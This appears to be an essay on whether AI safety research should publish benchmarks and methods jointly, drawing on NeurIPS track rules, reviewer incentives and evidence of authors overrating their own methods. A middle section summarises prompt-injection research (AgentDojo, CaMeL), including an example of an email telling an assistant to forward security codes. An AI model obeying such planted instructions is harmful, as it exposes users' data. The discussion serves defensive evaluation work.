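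A score of 61% might mean that the baseline is weak, or that no detector could do much better. To test whether the baseline could be beaten, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a more elaborate method, the abnormality module. The network learns to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, and an extra component then learns to tell clean examples from distorted ones. The average score rose from 80% to 97% on speech recordings and from 93% to 100% on digits. The speech result is fairly convincing because the training distortions were synthetic hiss and rumble, while the test used mostly real background noise from places like airports and restaurants. But the detailed results cover only speech and digits, so they don't show whether the baseline can be beaten on blog posts.

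Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that the module beat the baseline on some tasks, and they took this as a sign that further research would be worthwhile. They also told later researchers to choose their own datasets and use them to compare any new detector with the softmax baseline. This meant that nobody had to compete on a test that suited the module.

Eight months later, other researchers built on the baseline in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Their detector cut the share of abnormal images accepted as normal from 34.7% to 4.3% when set to accept 95% of normal images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its baseline as still hard to beat. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so the praise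 isn't independent, but the survey's entry on the paper doesn't mention the module.

Most of the paper's lasting contribution therefore came from the simple baseline. The module showed in 2016 that the baseline could be improved on, which readers would otherwise have learned in 2017.

### Finding faults in the test

People who spend months trying to raise a score tend to find ways to do it that the designers never intended. In the handover example, a checker could include almost every mistake in its notes by copying the whole log into each one. A team that saw its checker do this would start to penalise long notes, which would improve the benchmark.

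Known techniques can also find such faults, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows. AgentDojo tests agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an email might tell an AI assistant to forward the user's security codes. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. Every task comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so readers know a solution exists. Ordinary code checks the outcome, because an attack that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

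Debenedetti and colleagues tested four known defences on GPT-4o and proposed no new one. Without a defence, their main attack succeeded in up to 47.7% of cases. The most effective defence, a tool filter, lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. For example, an agent that only has to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them.

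That low figure is partly due to the test's design. In many cases the user's task only required reading and the attacker's required writing, so a crude filter could block the attack. In the 17% of cases where the user's task needed every tool that the attack needed, the filter couldn't help. Testing this known technique exposed a weakness in the benchmark, and Debenedetti and colleagues reported it and called for harder tasks.

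Months of tuning a method would probably reveal subtler faults in the benchmark. But if the team repairs the benchmark while tuning the method, the test cases come to depend on the method. The team can address this by writing new cases after the last repair. It can also learn all this privately, so the argument is a good reason to build a method alongside a benchmark, but almost no reason to publish them in the same paper.

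In March 2025, nine months after AgentDojo, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere released a defence called CaMeL and tested it on the benchmark. CaMeL uses two language models. According to TechSpot, one plans the actions as code and is never given the emails, while the other reads the emails but has no tools. The program that runs the code tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a risky action or prompt the user first. Debenedetti and colleagues had mentioned a similar design as a possible remedy for the tool filter's failures.

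CaMeL was well received. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that it broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it looked like an important advance.

However, it isn't a clean example of separation, because AgentDojo and CaMeL share two authors, Debenedetti and Tramèr, according to the reference list of *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026). The benchmark came first, so readers can be fairly sure that nobody wrote its original cases to suit CaMeL. But two of CaMeL's designers knew those cases as well as anyone, and could have unintentionally shaped the defence around them.

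Defences from other teams make a better example. *AgentArmor* (2025) compares its defence with all four that AgentDojo had run, so those baselines were still useful a year later. *PromptArmor* (2025), another defence tested on AgentDojo, leaves out a rival, SecAlign, because SecAlign did poorly on the benchmark's ordinary tasks even without an attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo. That is a lot of use for a benchmark released without a new defence. The drawback of separating the two was that AgentDojo's first readers couldn't know whether any defence would handle the 17% of cases the filter couldn't and still leave the agent useful.

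### The cost of delay

AgentDojo also shows how fast models change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after the first version of the paper and was the most capable model on the benchmark's ordinary tasks. The team had already run its defence experiments on GPT-4o, so the latest version of the paper doesn't test the defences on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against a recent model with no defence. If a benchmark appears in spring and the method in autumn, the two papers may cover different generations of models.

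But separate papers don't need to be six months apart. A team can post two preprints within a few weeks, cite each in the other, and test the same models in both. A joint paper can also cause the delay it is meant to prevent. If the benchmark is ready in March and the method in September, other teams have to wait six months for the benchmark. Another team took only eight months to produce a detector that improved on Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline.

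The case for speed is stronger when people are already suffering the harm. A team with a working safeguard should then release it as soon as possible, along with whatever evidence it has. If the benchmark is ready too, it makes sense to publish both. The same argument supports releasing whatever is ready, including a benchmark that is finished before the method.

A small team may still find two papers too much work, or fear that reviewers will reject a benchmark without a method. These pressures are real, but they come from how researchers publish and would be the same for an older threat.

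### When to publish both together

A joint paper is needed when readers would have good reason to doubt the benchmark unless they saw a working method, and no known technique can settle that doubt. This is most likely when the test has two conflicting goals and every simple baseline sacrifices one of them. WMDP (2024), for example, paired questions about hazardous knowledge with a technique for removing that knowledge, and a reader might well have doubted that a model could lose it and remain useful. Even then, the method only has to work, so the paper doesn't need to claim that it outperforms others.

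More often, pairing a benchmark with a method is merely convenient. A known technique already shows that the tasks can be solved and that scores can improve, and the team happens to have a new method ready. MACHIAVELLI fits this description, and so does most of what Hendrycks and Gimpel did. Publishing both together saves some work and does little harm if the team reports the known technique prominently and makes modest claims for its new method.

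Pairing a benchmark with a method does harm when the finished benchmark has to wait for the method, or when the team changes the cases or the scoring after seeing its method's results and then reports those results as a fair test. The paper may also omit the obvious baseline, which leaves the method's success as the only evidence that the benchmark works. In the handover example, the one-line instruction showed that the problem was tractable, so the team could have released its jobs with the instruction's score and tuned the checker while other groups got started.

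## What conferences reward

A less flattering explanation for joint papers is that researchers need to publish and reviewers want novelty. A paper with two new contributions looks more original than a paper with one. If this explanation is right, many researchers would pair a benchmark with a method even when the threat already had a test, and they would write "no benchmark exists" in the introduction mostly out of custom.

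The explanation requires that a conference's main track favours new methods, so that a benchmark alone struggles to get in, and that dataset tracks favour new benchmarks. It also requires that authors who have both can present their paper as either kind. NeurIPS is a good place to check these claims because it has published its rules, and often its reasons for them, since it opened a datasets track in 2021.

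### A separate track for benchmarks

The founders of that track openly acknowledged the bias towards methods. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that, in recent years, fewer than five accepted papers a year had proposed new datasets and only about ten had systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. The conference received 9,467 submissions in 2020 alone. Vanschoren and Yeung partly blamed reviewing guidelines written for papers about algorithms. Those guidelines were designed for anonymous authors, which is awkward for a dataset on a public website, and they lacked checks that a dataset needs, such as how its makers had collected it.

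They also wrote that a top score on a few popular benchmarks helped people with new methods get their papers accepted, while evaluations on lesser-known data were harder to publish. A team with a method therefore had good reason to use an established benchmark rather than write its own. The pressure to combine a benchmark and a method would have fallen mainly on people who had built a dataset and needed a method to get it into the conference.

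The new track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174, or 36%. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, Vanschoren and Yeung estimate that 55% of the accepted papers introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both. The 25% covers all papers that combined a dataset with a benchmark, whether or not they also had a new method.

In 2024, the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 1,820 submissions and accepted 25.3% of them, compared with 25.8% in the main track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). A typical benchmark paper therefore had about the same chance of acceptance as a typical methods paper. In 2025, NeurIPS reported that 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, so the claim that datasets tracks favour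 new benchmarks seems well supported.

Attitudes seem to have changed less than the rules. The track's 2025 chairs, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, still wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that "algorithmic innovation often takes center stage". When NeurIPS surveyed 851 authors that year, a quarter thought the quality of reviews needed to improve. Some complained that reviewers cared more about methodological novelty than real-world impact, even in this track, which is meant for datasets. NeurIPS doesn't report how many made this complaint.

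### Choosing a track

A team whose work fits both tracks has to choose one. Since at least 2022, NeurIPS has told such teams to consider their main contribution and how they want reviewers to assess it. In 2023 and 2024, it added that main-conference reviewing focused on "algorithmic advances, analysis, and applications".

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and widened it to cover the study of evaluation itself, including critiques of existing benchmarks. Under the call for papers, a submission need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. NeurIPS published worked examples in an FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026) and a blog post on contribution types, and several of them combine different types of contribution.

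| Example | What it contains | Track |
|---|---|---|
| *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) | A new fairness metric, with an algorithm that improves on it | Evaluations and Datasets |
| *Segment Anything* (2023) | A new image model, with the dataset used to train it | Main |
| Hypothetical architecture paper | A better-performing architecture, with some new evaluations | Main |
| Hypothetical legal study | Stress tests of language models on legal tasks, with lawyers' assessments | Evaluations and Datasets, or main if the tests chiefly support a new way of adapting a model |

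*Fairness Through Awareness* comes closest to a joint paper. It defines individual fairness, roughly the idea that a system should treat similar people similarly, and gives an algorithm for achieving it. It therefore pairs a way of measuring a problem with a way of reducing it, though it isn't strictly a benchmark paper, because a definition has no fixed set of tasks. NeurIPS acknowledges that the main track could have been an option because of the algorithm or the theory, but it assigns the paper to Evaluations and Datasets because the metric is the main contribution.

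A team can frame a combined paper for either track. In ambiguous cases, NeurIPS advises authors to choose the track based on how they want reviewers to evaluate the paper, and to frame the paper to match. But it forbids submitting a paper to several tracks or switching tracks later, and duplicates risk rejection from all of them without review.

The choice of track affects which half of the paper reviewers examine most closely. If the team with the handover notes submits to Evaluations and Datasets, reviewers should ask how it chose its 400 jobs, whether the scoring is sound and whether another team could rerun the test. If it submits to the main track, they are more likely to ask whether the checking model solves the problem better than earlier work did. Both sets of reviewer guidelines cover whether the evidence supports the claims, but neither specifically mentions whether the team tuned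 its method on its own test cases. A good reviewer may raise this anyway, but it would be better not to depend on that.

### What NeurIPS tells reviewers

NeurIPS's written criteria for 2026 give a team little reason to add a new method to a finished benchmark. In the main track, NeurIPS counts new tasks, problem framings and metrics as original, just as it does new methods, and considers insight from evaluating existing methods equally valuable. Under its guidelines for Evaluations and Datasets, a benchmark paper doesn't have to beat a baseline. NeurIPS also tells reviewers there that vague complaints about lack of novelty are unfair, and that they should cite the earlier work if they make one. It scheduled its first decisions under these rules for 24 September 2026, so it is too early to know how closely reviewers followed them.

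One rule does encourage teams to pair a benchmark with a method. A team may submit a training dataset only if it demonstrates that the data improves something, such as robustness or alignment. A team with 10,000 examples of honest handover notes would have to train a model on them and show that the model omits fewer mistakes from its own notes. The requirement is sensible because nobody can judge training data by looking at it, but it means the team evaluates something very like a method, probably on a test it built itself.

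The criteria also reward claims that a benchmark fills a gap. Reviewers have to judge whether a new benchmark addresses "a meaningful gap" or allows reliable comparison between methods. This applies whether the benchmark is published alone or with a method, so publishing them separately wouldn't remove the temptation to exaggerate the gap. NeurIPS's statement that new benchmarks are welcome when "scientifically justified" might help, if reviewers take it as a reason to ask for scores on the nearest existing tests.

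If a team found that those tests already detected the threat, the result would be useful to the field but hard to publish in the main track, where a negative result has to be surprising and change how people approach an important question. Negative results based on thorough experiments are easier to publish in the Evaluations and Datasets track. But a paper showing that no new benchmark was needed is still less attractive than one that introduces a new benchmark.

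Hidden test cases, which can protect a comparison from tuning, also earn little credit. A team may keep a private held-out set and describe it in the paper, but the main contribution has to be the public data. In 2025, NeurIPS already refused to let authors list private datasets as contributions. This is reasonable because reviewers can't inspect private data and other researchers can't build on it. But a team with limited time will tend to spend it on the public cases, which count towards acceptance.

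### Evidence on how reviewers behave

Research on what the field values mostly supports the idea that novelty helps, though less firmly than researchers' complaints might suggest. In the best-known study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, and noted line by line which qualities the authors presented as desirable. Novelty was among the most frequent, along with performance, generalization and building on past work. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society.

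The papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), so they all predate the datasets track. Two people labelled 40% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.61 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The study is good evidence of what successful authors emphasized, but weaker evidence about reviewers because it has no rejected papers for comparison.

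Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that authors often imply novelty through stock phrases such as "propose a technique" and "create a dataset", both of which can appear in the abstract of a paper that presents a benchmark and a method together.

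ICLR, a third large conference, offers evidence about actual decisions because it asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty in 2022 and 2023. For each scale, *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers among those on which reviewers largely agreed. On the technical scale, 93.5% of these papers were either rated high and accepted or rated low and rejected, as were 97.0% on the empirical scale.

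This is less impressive than it sounds. Liu and Zhai deliberately chose the extremes, and they warn that reviewers' novelty scores are hard to separate from their view of a paper's overall quality. The form also combined "novelty and significance" in a single rating, so a paper could score well for importance alone. The figures show, unsurprisingly, that reviewers rarely accept a paper they all consider unoriginal and insignificant.

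*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025) analyses more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and finds that authors' replies to reviewers were strongly associated with acceptance, often outweighing initial scepticism. This is also a correlation, and good papers are presumably easier to defend against criticism.

The most direct support for the cynical explanation comes from natural language processing. *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020) complains that reviewers routinely reject resource papers, which contribute data or tools, "simply for being resource papers", and that they are prejudiced against simple solutions. *LazyReview* (2025) includes both objections in its catalogue of lazy reviewing habits. If a team submits a benchmark with a one-line instruction as its reference baseline, reviewers may dismiss the benchmark as a mere resource and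 the baseline as too simple. The team therefore has a reason to replace the baseline with something elaborate. But the 2020 paper also argues that peer review is biased against truly novel work and towards work that nobody can object to, so reviewers may want only moderate novelty.

### How common joint papers are

No one appears to have published a count of accepted papers that combine a new benchmark with a new method, at NeurIPS or anywhere else. Ordinary ways of sorting papers tend to hide them. For example, *LINEAGE* (2026) uses a language model to give each paper one label, and instructs it to label any paper with a new method "methodology", even if the paper also introduces a dataset. If the model followed these instructions, a count of benchmark papers would leave out every paper that also had a new method. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) is more suitable because it records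 each of a paper's contributions separately and gives each one a type.

Such a count would help test whether authors pair benchmarks with methods because of incentives or because new threats lack tests. If authors add methods mainly to satisfy reviewers, pairing should have become rarer after 2021, when a benchmark alone became easier to publish, and it should be about as common for old threats as for new ones. If they pair the two because the threat has no test, joint papers should be concentrated among new threats. Until somebody does this, nobody knows how much of the pairing is due to incentives.

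Arithmetic suggests that the incentive to combine a benchmark and a method is weaker than people assume. Suppose a joint paper has a 25% chance of acceptance. If the team split it into two papers, each with the same 25% chance, it would average half a publication instead of a quarter. The chance of getting at least one accepted would be 44% if the decisions were independent. Combining would give more publications on average only if the two papers' chances added up to less than 25%. Two papers do take more work to write, and NeurIPS rejects submissions that are too similar to each other. Still, a researcher who only wanted more publications would usually split.

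The exception is a method that couldn't get accepted on its own. If a method beats its rivals only on its authors' own test, a separate paper about it would look weak, but in a joint paper it can benefit from the credit given to a useful benchmark. Researchers therefore probably have the most reason to combine the two when the evidence for the method is weakest.

### The status of replication

Incentives also affect whether anyone later checks a joint paper. NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026, which it describes as an experiment. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both confirmations and failures to reproduce. Studies must first be accepted by the journal TMLR. They don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, and their authors present them only at the conference's Sydney site. The track covers only claims published at top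 conferences and journals since 2025, which excludes safety methods that exist only as preprints.

Someone who wants to recheck a benchmark can also submit to Evaluations and Datasets, which accepts replications and stress tests of earlier evaluations and publishes them in the proceedings. A group that reran the handover benchmark with new jobs and found that the checker's lead had disappeared could submit there if it presented the result as a finding about the evaluation. This is an improvement on 2020, when such a paper would have had no obvious place at the conference. It still has to compete with papers that introduce something new.

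### What a motive can show

Even if researchers added the method to a joint paper to please reviewers, the benchmark may still be good, the method may still work, and the threat may still have lacked a test. People with ordinary career motives often do sound work, and their motives don't change the test cases.

A motive matters when a reader has to take the authors' word for something. How much a gap claim should persuade depends on how much more often authors make it when it is true than when it is false:

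odds of a gap after the claim = odds before × P(claim | gap) / P(claim | no gap)

The more authors gain from making a claim whether or not it is true, the less a reader learns from it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a gap exists. If authors claimed a gap in 90% of the cases where one existed and 10% of the cases where none did, the claim would raise that probability to 90%. If reviewers rewarded gap claims and authors made them in 60% of the cases where no gap existed, the same claim would raise it only to 60%.

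This discount applies to a claim made without evidence. If the team has published scores from the nearest existing tests, a reader can rely on those instead. The team's motive then matters only because it might have run the tests carelessly or chosen ones that were easy to fail, and other people can check both.

Authors have a motive to exaggerate whether or not they publish a benchmark and a method together. Those who publish a benchmark alone gain just as much from claiming a gap, and those who attack an existing benchmark gain from finding it broken, since NeurIPS rewards that too. A reviewer who suspects exaggeration will learn more by asking which existing tests the team ran, and what the results were, than by speculating about why it wrote the paper.

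## How far authors overrate methods they test themselves

The fourth premise of the defence was that a team's own test can support its claims about its method. Safety research is too young to have much of a record on this. Statistics and bioinformatics have a longer one, because researchers in those fields constantly produce new methods and others later retest many of them.

*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) named this problem. Referees and journals in computational biology required researchers to compare any new method with existing ones, so they had to evaluate their own work against its competitors. Their own method came out best in "an unreasonable majority of cases". Stolovitzky had an interest in this conclusion because he co-develops DREAM, a contest in which the organisers set the test and other people submit methods. But *Putting benchmarks in their rightful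 place* (Peters, Brenner and colleagues, 2018) also reports that essentially every publication introducing a method claims it performs better than all the others, and that not all of these claims can be correct.

Counting how often authors report that their own method wins can't show that they exaggerate. Each new method may really have improved on everything before it, in which case every claim was correct when it was made. To show that authors do exaggerate, someone with no stake in which method wins has to compare the same methods again.

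### Later comparisons of the same methods

The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks about programs that match short fragments of DNA to their place in a genome. Every speaker showed a table that ranked their own program first and Bowtie, someone else's program, second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a reason to want first place but little reason to favor any particular program for second.

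Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, are more cautious about rankings of this kind. Authors spend most of their effort on their own method and may run all the others badly, so the order among the others may mean little. Boulesteix and Eugster ask for *neutral comparisons*, in which the comparison is the main purpose of the paper and the authors choose the methods, data and scoring rationally. The authors should also be reasonably neutral themselves, which would probably rule out someone who published a rival method six months earlier.

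Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, counted how often new methods that beat older ones when introduced also beat them in later comparisons. They studied techniques for cleaning raw data from a chip that measures methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 sites. From 27 studies they took pairs of techniques that had been compared at least twice, first in the paper introducing the newer one and later in a paper whose authors had developed neither. They counted wins by whole paper and then by the separate parts of each paper, with a tie counting as half a win.

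| Unit | Newer method won in the paper introducing it | Newer method won in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Parts of papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Both columns cover the same pairs, so general progress in the field can't explain the difference between them. The newer method still did better in more than half of the later comparisons, so some of the progress was real, but the papers introducing the methods made it look far more reliable than it was.

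The study has weaknesses, most of which Buchka and colleagues point out. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be optimistic. The comparisons overlap, so the team couldn't calculate confidence intervals. The team also recorded only which method won, not by how much, so the 30-point gap in the first row is a gap in how often authors' methods win. Readers can't use it to work out how many points to subtract from a particular score.

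### Sixty-eight best methods

In the most lopsided count, 68 of the 69 studies that proposed and tested a method reported that their own was the best overall. The count comes from *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), which examined how researchers evaluate their variants of SMOTE. SMOTE is a technique from 2002 for data in which one class is rare, such as fraudulent payments among ordinary ones. It creates artificial examples of the rare class by picking points between real ones.

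These authors do report some unfavourable results, and 41 of the 68 mention an exception themselves. Where papers printed scores for both their own method and plain SMOTE, the new method won 79.0% of the 1,395 comparisons that had a winner. In Buchka and colleagues' table, authors likewise won less often in the separate parts (83%) than in the whole papers (95%). Much of the exaggeration seems to enter when authors sum up, so a reader will often learn more from the table of results than from the sentence describing it.

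The single exception is a 2025 preprint by Yadav and Vijay, who found their new method no better than simple alternatives. It is also the only one of the 69 studies with a protocol registered in advance. One study can't show that registration made the difference, because researchers who register a protocol may also be the kind who would publish a disappointing result anyway. The preprint was also the only study to include plain class weighting, which makes mistakes on the rare class count for more during training. The other 68 might have reported less impressive results if they had compared their methods with class weighting too.

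Intharah and colleagues found that a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. This could happen if all 68 were right and methods were steadily improving, but then the gains would add up. In 2019 Kovács, who had no stake in the ranking, tested 85 methods for creating rare examples on 104 datasets. He measured them by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. After seventeen years of reported improvements on plain SMOTE, the best method beat it by only 0.003 to 0.009 for each of four learning algorithms. SMOTE itself had raised the average for one of those algorithms by much more, from 0.857 to 0.900.

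Intharah and colleagues picked prominent papers by hand, so the proportion may differ among lesser-known ones. AI systems did much of the reading and coding under the team's written rules, and people checked samples. Neither limitation seems likely to change the overall finding.

The way authors chose settings may explain how so many of their methods won. In 35 of the 71 studies that ran experiments, the authors tuned their own method's settings, or the amount of resampling, on the data they then used to evaluate it. They also often put uneven effort into tuning the methods they compared. One team picked the best of 294 configurations of its own method and the best of two for SMOTE. If all the configurations were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of 294 would on average score about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of two about 0.6. Real configurations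 of one method get similar scores, so the actual advantage would be smaller, but it would still favour the team's own method.

### Selection without dishonesty

A team can produce a misleading lead without falsifying anything. Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that the measured difference between them varies from one test design to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. A design here means a particular choice of cases, scoring rule and settings. The team tries ten independent designs and reports the one on which its own method does best. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected lead is

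1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points

even though the true lead is zero. If the method were truly 5 points better on every design, the team would report a lead of about 8.

If the methods are equal, a team that tries ten designs will almost certainly find at least one on which its own method is ahead, because the chance that all ten favour the rival is about 1 in 1,000. A lead of 4 points or more, twice the standard deviation, would look convincing. A single design produces such a lead about 2% of the time, but the best of ten does so about 21% of the time. An ordinary significance test on the reported design won't reveal the problem, because it assumes that the team tried only one.

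In practice, the designs that one team tries are not independent. They usually share many of the same cases, so if luck favours the method on one design, it tends to favour it on the others. When every pair of designs has the same correlation ρ, the expected lead becomes

1.54 × 2 × √(1 − ρ)

Luck shared by all the designs doesn't affect which one the team picks, so only the remaining variation contributes to the lead. The table gives the expected lead, in points, when the two methods are equally good, again with a standard deviation of 2.

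| Designs tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

In the handover example, ten ways of scoring the same 400 jobs would probably be close to the right-hand column, while ten newly written sets of jobs would be closer to the left. Correlation reduces only the part of the lead that comes from choosing. The shared luck remains in the reported result and may help or hurt the method.

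Teams usually bias an evaluation toward their own method through a series of small decisions, and rarely by setting out to try ten designs and keep the best. A team might notice that its scoring rule treats a sensible answer as wrong and correct it, then drop a batch of ambiguous cases. It looks for a bug when its own method gets a terrible score but moves on when a rival method does. Boulesteix and Eugster describe this last habit, as do Buchka and colleagues. Each decision has a good reason, but the team is more likely to look for that reason when its own method is losing.

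Selection can also happen when every team runs a single honest test. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams testing the same idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees an improvement by chance, and the tenth gets one by adjusting the method to its data. Readers then find two papers in favour and none against.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how far reasonable choices can change a real ranking. They started from a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting survival from cancer patients' clinical and molecular data. The original study had used 18 datasets. Nießl and colleagues varied four choices:

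- which datasets to include (nine options)
- which of two performance measures to use
- how to fill in a score when a method failed to run (four options)
- how to combine the scores across datasets (four options)

That gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of the same study, all more or less defensible. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four others came second. The remaining method, Kaplan–Meier, ignores everything known about the individual patient, yet it still came third in some versions. Ten of the 13 came last or tied for last at least once.

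Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic researcher, since a real one is unlikely to run all 288 versions. The simulated researcher makes the four choices one at a time, each time keeping the option that works best for a favoured method. That process moved eight of the 13 methods to the best rank they reached in any version, and three more to within one place of their best. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

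The rankings were still far from random. A method that used only clinical information came first or second in about half of the 288 versions. Ranks also exaggerate instability, because a small change in score can move a method several places when the scores are close. But readers normally see only one version, and they can't tell from the paper when the authors chose it.

### Swapping the tests

A more direct check is to take two methods for the same job and run each on the test designed by the other's authors. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues did this for two pairs in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022). PINSPlus and NEMO group cancer patients by their molecular data. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. The researchers first reran each method on its authors' own test, and all four did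 well, as the original papers had claimed. They then swapped the datasets, rival methods and scoring between the two methods in each pair.

| Method | On its authors' design | On the other authors' design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly ahead of three rivals | Fourth at best, near last on some measures |
| NEMO | Ahead overall, by a smaller margin | Still ahead of the rivals |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Below every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
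| MBCdeg | Good in many settings, with failures its authors discuss | Below every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse in other teams' tests, mainly because the data changed. This is surprising for PINSPlus, because its team and NEMO's used the same public archive of cancer data. All ten cancer types in NEMO's test had also been in PINSPlus's own test, where PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in nine of the ten. But the teams prepared the data differently, such as in how they handled missing values and which measurements they kept. On the data as NEMO's team prepared it, PINSPlus was among the worst methods on survival. Few readers would think to check whether data preparation favors a team's own method.

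NEMO was the only one of the four methods to keep its position. Its authors had tested it by adding it to a comparison study they had already published, so they had little chance to shape the test around its results. This fits the selection explanation well, but with only four methods it could easily be a coincidence.

Nießl and colleagues give two innocent reasons why a method might do worse in another team's test, and they don't accuse any of the four teams of skewing its own. The first is that Nießl and colleagues set the methods' parameters themselves, and the inventors might have set them better. The second is that a method may be good at something the other test doesn't require. SFMEB, for example, doesn't need the data to be normalised (put on a common scale), a step that other methods can get wrong. Its inventors reasonably tested it on data where normalising is error-prone, but the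 other team's data gave it no chance to show this advantage.

Errors can also make the authors' own method look worse. A mistake in the code behind SFMEB's original results made some rival methods look better than they were, and correcting it increased SFMEB's lead.

Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from four methods, each with one outside test. They wanted to include more methods, but most of the papers they considered lacked usable code to reproduce the results. The four they used probably came from more careful teams than average, so the experiment may well understate the problem.

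### Calculating home advantage

The same comparison gives a way to put a number on home advantage. It is the method's lead over a rival on its authors' own test, minus its lead over the same rival on an outside test:

home advantage = (method − rival) on the authors' test − (method − rival) on the outside test

Suppose a method scores 90 on its authors' test and a rival scores 70. On another group's test, the method scores 74 and the rival again scores 70. The method's lead falls from 20 points to 4, so its home advantage is 16 points, or four-fifths of the original lead.

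Using the lead instead of the method's own score allows for the possibility that one test is harder. If both methods had dropped by 16 points, the home advantage would be zero. The calculation assumes that a point means about the same on both tests. If every known method scored between 68 and 75 on the outside test, a lead of 4 points there would be impressive. Both leads also contain chance error. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the leads has a standard error of about 2.8. A home advantage of 16 would then be far too large to put down to chance, but one of 3 could easily be due to chance.

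If a method's lead is much larger on its authors' own test than on someone else's, that doesn't show they tuned the method to their test, because the two tests may measure different things. The handover checker could lead on a test of arithmetic slips and lose that lead on a test of errors of judgement, even if its authors never looked at a test case while building it. Its lead on arithmetic slips would still be real, but the authors would be wrong to claim that it catches mistakes in general.

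The choice of scoring rule alone can make a method look better in its developers' tests than in outside ones. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling in their own benchmark, on 636 combinations of a dataset and a learning algorithm. SMOTE won 83.5% of them by G-mean, which is high only when a classifier does well on both the rare and the common class. It won only 49.7% of the same combinations by AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks rare cases above common ones. A team that used G-mean would therefore report an advantage that an outside test using AUC would not show, even if the team had tuned nothing to particular cases.

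A third test can separate the two explanations. Suppose another group writes new handover jobs to the original specification, including the arithmetic slips, and the method leads by 18 points on them. Then only about 2 of the 16 points come from tuning and selection, and the other 14 come from the change in the kind of mistake. The authors could keep their result and narrow their claim. If the lead were only 5 points, most of the original result would have depended on the authors' particular cases, and they could claim little from it.

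### What carries over to a new safety problem

None of this evidence comes from joint papers on AI safety, and there are reasons to expect both more and less exaggeration there.

Overrating is likely to be worse for new safety problems because teams have more freedom in how they test their methods. The teams behind PINSPlus and NEMO chose from a public archive of cancer data, and most of the SMOTE studies used at least some standard datasets. A team with a new safety problem writes the whole test. That involves far more choices than the four that gave Nießl and colleagues their 288 versions, and most of them don't appear in the paper.

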